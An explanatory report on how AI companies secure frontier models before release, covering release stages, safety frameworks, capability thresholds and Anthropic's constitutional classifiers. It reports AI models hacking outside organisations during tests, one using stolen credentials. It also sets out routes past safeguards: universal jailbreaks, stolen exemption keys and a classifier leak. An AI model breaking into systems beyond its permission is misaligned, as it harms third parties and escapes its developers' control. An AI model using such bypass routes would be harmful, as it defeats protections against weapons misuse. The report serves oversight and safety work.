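# Corporate responsibility for securing more capable AI models before release

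## What it means to require safeguards before release

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said it had paused the general release of new models, meaning release to any paying or registered user. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the reason was that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and block or flag dangerous ones.

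Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model follows the norm that a developer should have protection in place before it releases a new capability, with more protection for more capable models. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a model causes harm, through misuse, theft or its own actions. If a safeguard arrives a month after release, the model goes unprotected for that month, and nobody can undo what users did with it in that time. A safeguard that suits one model may also be too weak for its successor. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

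The norm applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level reached so far, and to the frontier developers that make them. Amodei has also argued for making it law. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for the authorities to block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went beyond individual releases and argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

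The demand is that companies put robust security layers in place before they release a model. Each layer is a safeguard meant to stop harm that the others miss. Engineers call this defence in depth, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* defines as the use of several layers of control so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. "Robust" therefore describes the layers as a whole, and a company can claim that its security is robust while admitting that any single layer will sometimes fail.

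### Origins in 2023

OpenAI held back its GPT-2 text generator in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots, but holding models back took shape as an industry-wide expectation in 2023. That July, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments. In October, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to company practice written for the AI Safety Summit it hosted the following month.

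The guide has nine parts, and six of them cover what many companies had already promised in July: to test their models, share information about them, protect them from theft, give outsiders a way to report flaws, label AI-generated material and research the risks of AI. The UK government put readiness to stop under a separate heading, "responsible capability scaling". A developer that follows this practice assesses a model's risks, decides in advance how much risk it will accept and which mitigations each level of risk requires, and prepares to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a level before the mitigations are ready. The guide also adds preventing misuse after release to the July list.

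The guide recommends that companies warn customers beforehand if they may have to cut access to a model, and that they plan to limit the disruption, since a company will be reluctant to order a pause that would wreck its customers' businesses. But the UK government described the guide as a "potential menu" and said that it was not mandating any particular combination of measures. The guide is good evidence of what officials considered responsible practice in 2023, but it doesn't show that anyone had agreed to all of it.

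### What security covers

Companies, officials and journalists use the word "security" for three problems, which differ in who does the harm. In misuse, a user with ordinary access gets the model to help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. In theft, an outsider or a disloyal employee copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In unauthorised action, the model does something that neither its users nor its developer wanted. A company can do well on one of these problems while failing at another.

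Even classifiers that catch every dangerous request can't protect a stolen model, because they run alongside it on the company's servers and a thief can copy the weights without them. The UK government added that people who obtain a stolen or leaked model may also be able to remove its remaining protections. Companies therefore need separate defences against theft. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the research institute RAND, lists 262 controls meant to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that a company could introduce them over six to 12 months.

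A company that adopted all 262 would still have to decide what its customers may ask for. In September 2026, Anthropic released two products that, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anybody can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only to users in the company's trusted access programmes. The products differ in their user-facing safeguards, while protecting the weights is the same task for both.

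An AI model can take unauthorised actions even when nobody has stolen it and no customer is misusing it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026, most of which the companies themselves disclosed. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google reported that its Gemini model had got into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities, in one case by guessing passwords. The cases do not all have the same cause. Meta, whose Muse model also hacked a company, blamed a misconfigured test that had left the model with internet access, which is at least partly a human error. Still, better misuse classifiers and better security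 for the weights are not designed to stop a model from attacking other people's computers during its developer's own tests.

An obedient model does not solve the other two problems either. A model that does exactly what its user asks is under control, which also makes it useful to a criminal. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that preventing misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them, while controlling a model depends on careful training, the ability to look inside the model, and the developer's willingness to hold it back "when something looks wrong".

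Older guidance does not always cover all of this. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance covers theft, loss, misuse and exploitation, and its advice on insider threats concerns a firm's staff, but it does not discuss a model taking unauthorised actions. When a company declares a model secure, it is therefore useful to ask whom the model is secure against.

### Stages at which a company can wait

"Before release" sounds like a single moment, but a company can stop at any of several points, and each leaves different risks open.

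The earliest point at which a company can wait for safeguards is before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Pretraining produces the weights, and until they exist nobody can steal or misuse them. The UK government warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system can lead to harm, because the system may leak or cause damage while only staff are using it. The drawback of waiting this early is that the company has to estimate what the new model will be able to do from earlier or similar ones. Anthropic nevertheless moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*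 that Amodei called the step proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased system, "Model 2", heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model used only internally doesn't need a classifier to detect misuse by the public, but someone could still steal its weights, and it could still take unauthorised actions inside or outside the company's systems.

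In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources were alarmed by the widening gap between AI's power and human control of it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. A promise not to release a model is therefore narrower than it appears. Before release, waiting for safeguards means limiting what staff and internal systems may do with the model. Anthropic said it had done this with one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

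With limited access, the company releases a model only to chosen users or organisations, as with Mythos 5.1. It knows who these users are and can cut them off, and fewer people could use the model to do harm. The UK government recommended small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones so that the developer can notice damage while it is still small. The protection depends on how well the company chooses users and how careful they are with their accounts.

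General release removes that filter, so the safeguards have to withstand anyone who signs up. The company can still tighten them or withdraw the model afterwards, unless it has published the weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people hold. Adding tools or internet access to an existing model can also require a new release decision, because a model that was safe enough when it only produced text may not be safe enough once it can act on websites. The UK government counted such additions as a further stage of deployment.

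Even careful reporting often confuses the stages. Johnson's article conflates the six-week delay with the pause in public release, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* keeps them separate. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to hold the company to its word. The six-week delay applied to pretraining. Ending the pause in general release depended on better classifiers, and Amodei gave no date when he stated that condition.

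### Duty, accountability and liability

Saying that a company is responsible for securing its models can mean that it must act before release, that it must answer for its decisions, or that it must pay for any harm that follows.

The duty applies before anyone knows whether harm will occur. In the UK government's version, the developer promises in advance to take certain steps only if specific mitigations are in place. Many companies tie such promises to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. One argument for putting the duty into law is that companies can change rules they set for themselves. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would make it law and let regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable, as Mathur explained in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The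 same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with shared safety measures and independent oversight, according to Business Standard.

Accountability means that someone must explain and defend the decision to release a model, whether or not anything goes wrong. Within a company, specific people must be responsible for each release. The UK government suggested that boards approve the safety policy and that identified individuals answer for key decisions. The company must also disclose information to the public. Amodei has said that the purpose of the transparency laws Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois is to have developers reveal their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Such disclosure lets outsiders criticise a decision but does not by itself give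 them the power to stop it.

Liability arises after harm, usually in court, and ends in compensation. Amodei thinks a developer whose carelessness leads to harm should be liable for it, even if it obeyed the AI legislation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both men also think that liability alone cannot ensure safety, in Mowshowitz's view because the incentives are misaligned. The economics of accidents offers one explanation. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages does little to discourage a catastrophe that would cost many times its value.

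A company can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If a company releases a model with classifiers it knows to be weak, and by luck nobody exploits them, it has breached its duty and owes the public an explanation, but there is no injured person to compensate. If a company tests its safeguards thoroughly and an attack that no expert had foreseen still gets through, it must account for the release but may owe no compensation under a rule based on fault.

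The duty and the liability also influence each other. Courts in common-law countries generally treat industry custom as evidence, but not conclusive proof, of what reasonable care requires. If frontier developers routinely wait for adequate safeguards before release, plaintiffs could cite that practice against a developer that did not.

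## Deciding how much protection a model needs

Judging whether a company took reasonable care requires knowing how much care the model called for. Frontier developers set this out in advance in a document usually called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

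### From a path to harm to a set of safeguards

The company starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm, including who that person is, what they lack and what the model would supply. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use an existing type of chemical or biological weapon but lack the know-how. Another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that wants to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. This team has plenty of know-how but lacks one of the few world-leading specialists who could design such a weapon.

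The threat model determines which abilities the company has to measure. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was concerned about the model helping with long, end-to-end weapons work, beyond what people could already do without language models. A model that recites a commonly available fact adds nothing to that risk, so the company needs to measure how much further people get with the model than without it. That difference depends on what other tools the comparison assumes people have. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If it compared each model with the latest rival product, every release could look like a small step while the total danger kept growing.

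Testers also have to try as hard as a real attacker would. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Still, a weak test makes a model look less capable than it is, so the model may get too little protection.

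The company then compares the result with a capability threshold. Many thresholds depend on phrases that somebody has to interpret, such as "significantly help". Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has "dramatically" accelerated. It defines this as a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

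Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of gains into one, and those gains multiply. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so a developer moving at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic points out that making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

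Finally, the company looks up which safeguards the threshold requires. How strong they must be depends on the attacker in the threat model. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams cannot reliably bypass the safeguards or opportunistically steal the weights. For new weapons, the safeguards must also hold against well-funded teams. Anthropic thinks this would probably mean securing the weights to roughly RAND's SL4, one level above SL3, which has 262 controls.

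### Margins and repeat testing

A company needs to start building safeguards while a model is still some distance below the threshold at which they're required, since building them may take months. The company also can't test continuously, and between tests the model may gain abilities that nobody predicted.

Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a company tests its models each time effective compute grows fourfold, a model that is more than a factor of six away from the threshold at one test should still be below it at the next. But it is hard to know how far away the threshold is. In its 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such distances with confidence.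 It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling and research would change the results.

According to the same review, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That argument is fair, but a longer interval also calls for a larger margin. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It also does so within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed.

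A model may need new tests even if its weights stay the same. Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can make an old model more capable, and attackers can discover new ways round its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives both as reasons for developers to keep checking that their safeguards work. A model may also need another review before more people get access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and for what it can reach.

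### The three main frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds but attach different consequences to them. The table covers Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, call its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

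| Framework | What triggers stronger safeguards | Do missing safeguards block release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training to make existing chemical or biological weapons. CB-2: a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Further thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and automated research. | Not in every case. Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections, but commits to delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only in two competitive situations. |
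| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High: the model could amplify existing paths to severe harm. Critical: it could open up new ones. The categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. | Yes. At High, safeguards must be sufficient before deployment. At Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development. |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels" for misuse (including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), for AI research, and for models that might undermine human control. | Yes, for external launches. The company first reviews a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. |

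OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework can block a release, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. It now commits to delay a model that passes the automated-research threshold if it has a significant lead over its rivals, or if it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can show that they have contained the risk.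 Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

The thresholds for weapons don't trigger either commitment. At CB-1, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as those it already has, and it expects these to meet the standard it recommends to the whole industry. At CB-2, it promises to extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of dangerous request. It recommends that the industry go further at CB-2 and adopt safeguards that even well-funded teams could not reliably defeat. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own, less demanding plan is therefore the standard for judging whether it has kept its word after a model crosses CB-2, though not for judging whether its protections are adequate.

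Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving away from fixed lists of controls. Anthropic considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (in reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions). An argument can cover a safeguard nobody had thought of when the company wrote its framework, but a list is easier to check. Anthropic acknowledges that two developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

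### When a company cannot rule an ability out

Tests often leave a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company can apply the stricter safeguards anyway, which is known as precautionary activation.

Anthropic had to decide how much protection Claude Opus 4 needed in May 2025. Its policy at the time had several AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each a set of protections. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, whose security measures were meant to stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who did not work for a state. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 if a model reached the relevant threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

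Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that a model in the near future might. Opus 4 then did better than earlier models in internal tests of how well it could advise novices on producing biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who told TIME that a user might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but released it with classifiers against dangerous requests and tighter controls on the weights. It also said that it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and that it might relax the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

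A company deciding how much protection a model needs has to weigh the harm from too little protection against the burden of too much. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the burden of the safeguards, including on legitimate users whom they wrongly block. Precaution is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm would be a thousand times the burden, the company should act on any probability above one in a thousand. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these quantities, but the inequality explains why a company shouldn't wait for proof when the harm could be catastrophic. Precaution is also easier to justify when the safeguards are narrow, because they burden legitimate users less.

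Anthropic also said it activated ASL-3 early so that it could develop and refine the protections before it needed them. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

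Applying stronger safeguards as a precaution has limits. A company can only activate safeguards it has already built, so it still has to rule out that the model needs the level above. It may also have less incentive to find out what the model can do, since the answer would no longer change its safeguards. The public then knows that the model has stronger protection, but not whether the model needs it.

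### Vague thresholds

For a threshold to constrain a company, two people with the same test results should usually agree on whether the model has crossed it. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and their colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, examined how close developers come to this. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with quotations and their reasoning.

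Among the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among them would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers outside the familiar categories. Many also wrote in their frameworks only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and left unclear who had the final say.

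Stelling and colleagues ask companies to pair each measurable threshold for danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, with a measurable standard for safeguards, such as how often they must stop an attack. If a model reaches that threshold, the company has to meet the standard or pause, and it should be able to show why meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. Otherwise, a company could list classifiers, account checks and monitoring as defence in depth without giving any reason to think that they are enough together, and they may not be, since several layers can all miss the same attack.

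The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Some of the grading was subjective, and AI developers have had far less time than airlines to work out good practice. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework since, so the 34% applies to an older version. The finding about vague language is more reliable than the ranking because readers can check it against the frameworks.

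Numerical limits alone don't settle how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a shared capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also doesn't show whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, since two models could predict text equally well while only one of them had learned to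 break into computers. OpenAI proposes using perplexity together with other tests, and much of the assessment would still depend on those.

### Tests that no longer discriminate

A test is informative only if a dangerous model and a safe one would get different results. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the company can no longer tell from a high score whether a model has crossed the threshold, and has to rely on expert judgement.

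Anthropic reported this problem in February 2026 with its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a model did cross it, Anthropic's policy required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage without conceding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, which meant that a wrong judgement about the threshold would do less damage.

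By November outsiders disagreed with Anthropic's reading. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined the company's August risk report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

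METR also studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports these figures and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the central estimate fits her reading, but METR's range also allows for a model that falls short. The threshold also requires a forecast, because the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

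Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has crossed a capability threshold. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). When a threshold is this hard to assess, a company does better to prepare as if it has crossed it than to keep refining its estimate.

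### Rules that change as a model approaches them

Companies need to be able to correct a bad threshold. But they write their own frameworks, and they feel the most pressure to change them when a threshold is about to require expensive protection.

The best-known dispute concerns Claude Opus 4. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would always know what the next danger looked like before it had a model close to it. On the day Opus 4 was released, Obsolete, a publication about AI, pointed out that Anthropic had put the model under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that Anthropic had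 also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4, and that these were still missing.

Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise in the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive grouped in neat levels. It committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. So the company did not break the policy in force when it released Opus 4, and the charge that it concealed the change is too strong, although Obsolete found that the main version history didn't clearly flag it. The more serious criticism is that Anthropic gave up the promise less than two months before it would have applied, and then had to rule out ASL-4 without the detailed tests it had said it would have ready.

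Anthropic changed its policy again about a week before the release. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that its threat model for weapons depended on many people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft by an employee. That reasoning follows the procedure properly, since it starts with the path to harm and then chooses the safeguard. It would have been more convincing if Anthropic had published it well before a model was waiting for release.

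Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. It clarified its definition of doubled progress in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a constant overall rate may simply continue. But the change excludes a case in which AI is already doing much of the work. In May, Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold to match the threat more closely.

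In similar circumstances, OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later designated the model Critical. The revision does not necessarily weaken the rules. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added about 20% computing overhead, which it would have avoided if it had only wanted looser rules.

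Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. They warned that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening its commitments unless it publishes its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic's changelog does this, which is why critics can argue about the details. A company that changes a threshold when one of its models is close to reaching it could go further by assessing the model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results before release.

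## Building the safeguards around a public model

Suppose a man with an undergraduate science degree asks Claude Opus 4 to help him make a biological weapon. He fits Anthropic's threat model for existing weapons, and he would have to get past several layers of safeguards to get a useful answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company built them.

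Anthropic assumed that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting them would probably require a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because a single one could provide answers throughout the project. It read its standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to a weapon, not a perfect defence. It also admitted that its protection was weaker against people who need only a little help, or who choose a kind of weapon it had not focused on.

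### Opening an account

When the man signs up, the company has only what he tells it about himself, and perhaps his payment details and rough location. It doesn't yet know what he will ask. It can turn away people it has already banned, but not a stranger with a clean record. Stricter identity checks would stop more people, but they would also delay sign-ups, reduce users' privacy and drive away some customers.

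A company also can't enforce a restriction that depends on user information it hasn't collected. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

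The account layer can also switch off later layers. Anthropic exempted some customers from Opus 4's real-time classifiers because their legitimate work required it. Its staff vetted these customers, checking whether each organisation was genuine, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its own systems secure. The exemptions give attackers a reason to steal these customers' API keys, the credentials that let software use the model, because anyone with such a key also bypasses the classifiers. Anthropic therefore monitors how exempt customers use the model and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.

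### The model's own refusal

Once the man has an account and asks his question, the model may refuse because its developers trained it to. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's safeguards staff discuss with the fine-tuning teams how Claude should behave. If tests turn up harmful answers, the teams can change the reward models that score answers during training, or change the system prompt, which gives the deployed model its standing instructions.

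Trained refusal covers every subject and adds almost no computation, because the model is running anyway. The model can see the whole conversation, so it can answer the harmless part of a request and decline the rest. But it can't check what users say about themselves, and a security tester and an attacker may write exactly the same words. Refusal also doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse, and with claims of authorisation it could not verify, somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

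Training alone is also weak against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model protected only by its training refused just 14% of a collection of them. Fine-tuning on a customer's own data can also weaken a model's refusals, so Anthropic filters that data for harmful material and tests the fine-tuned model. Amodei called classifiers a "second line of defense" in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

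### Classifiers on the request and the answer

Because misuse classifiers are separate from the main model, an input that wins over the main model does not necessarily get past them.

Sharma and colleagues, all on or working with Anthropic's safeguards team, first wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry. They had a language model write requests and answers for each category, then translated, reworded and disguised these examples and trained the classifiers on them. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one, because a classifier trained without it tends to flag harmless chemistry too. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

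The first version used two classifiers. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set level, the system cut the answer off. Checking during writing means users don't have to wait for the full answer, but they keep any text they received before the cutoff. The surrounding software also has to stop the answer when the classifier flags it. In one trial, a fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

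The classifiers on Opus 4 covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not have blocked a request for help with fraud. Even for these weapons, Anthropic did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. The narrow scope reduces false alarms. Anthropic argues that it also gives ordinary users less reason to look for jailbreaks, since the classifiers seldom block them and users whose legitimate work is blocked can apply for an exemption.

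Sharma and colleagues found that this protection increased computing use by 23.7% and the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) described a design that needs less computing. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Testers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt, but the classifier needed 50% more computing. To reduce this, the researchers added a lighter first stage that only decides which exchanges the classifier should examine. It can flag exchanges liberally because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but does not block anyone.

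The first stage in the final design is a linear probe. As Claude writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations, which it normally uses only to produce the next token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total signals danger. In training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a harmless answer flagged. Probes need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

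If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). From December 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran this system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

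| Design tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that added computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The saving in computing is real, but the new design deserves less credit for the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design already refused only 0.073%, and adding the probe raised refusals slightly compared with the design before it. The 0.05% also includes any requests the system was right to refuse, although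 these are probably a tiny part of the total.

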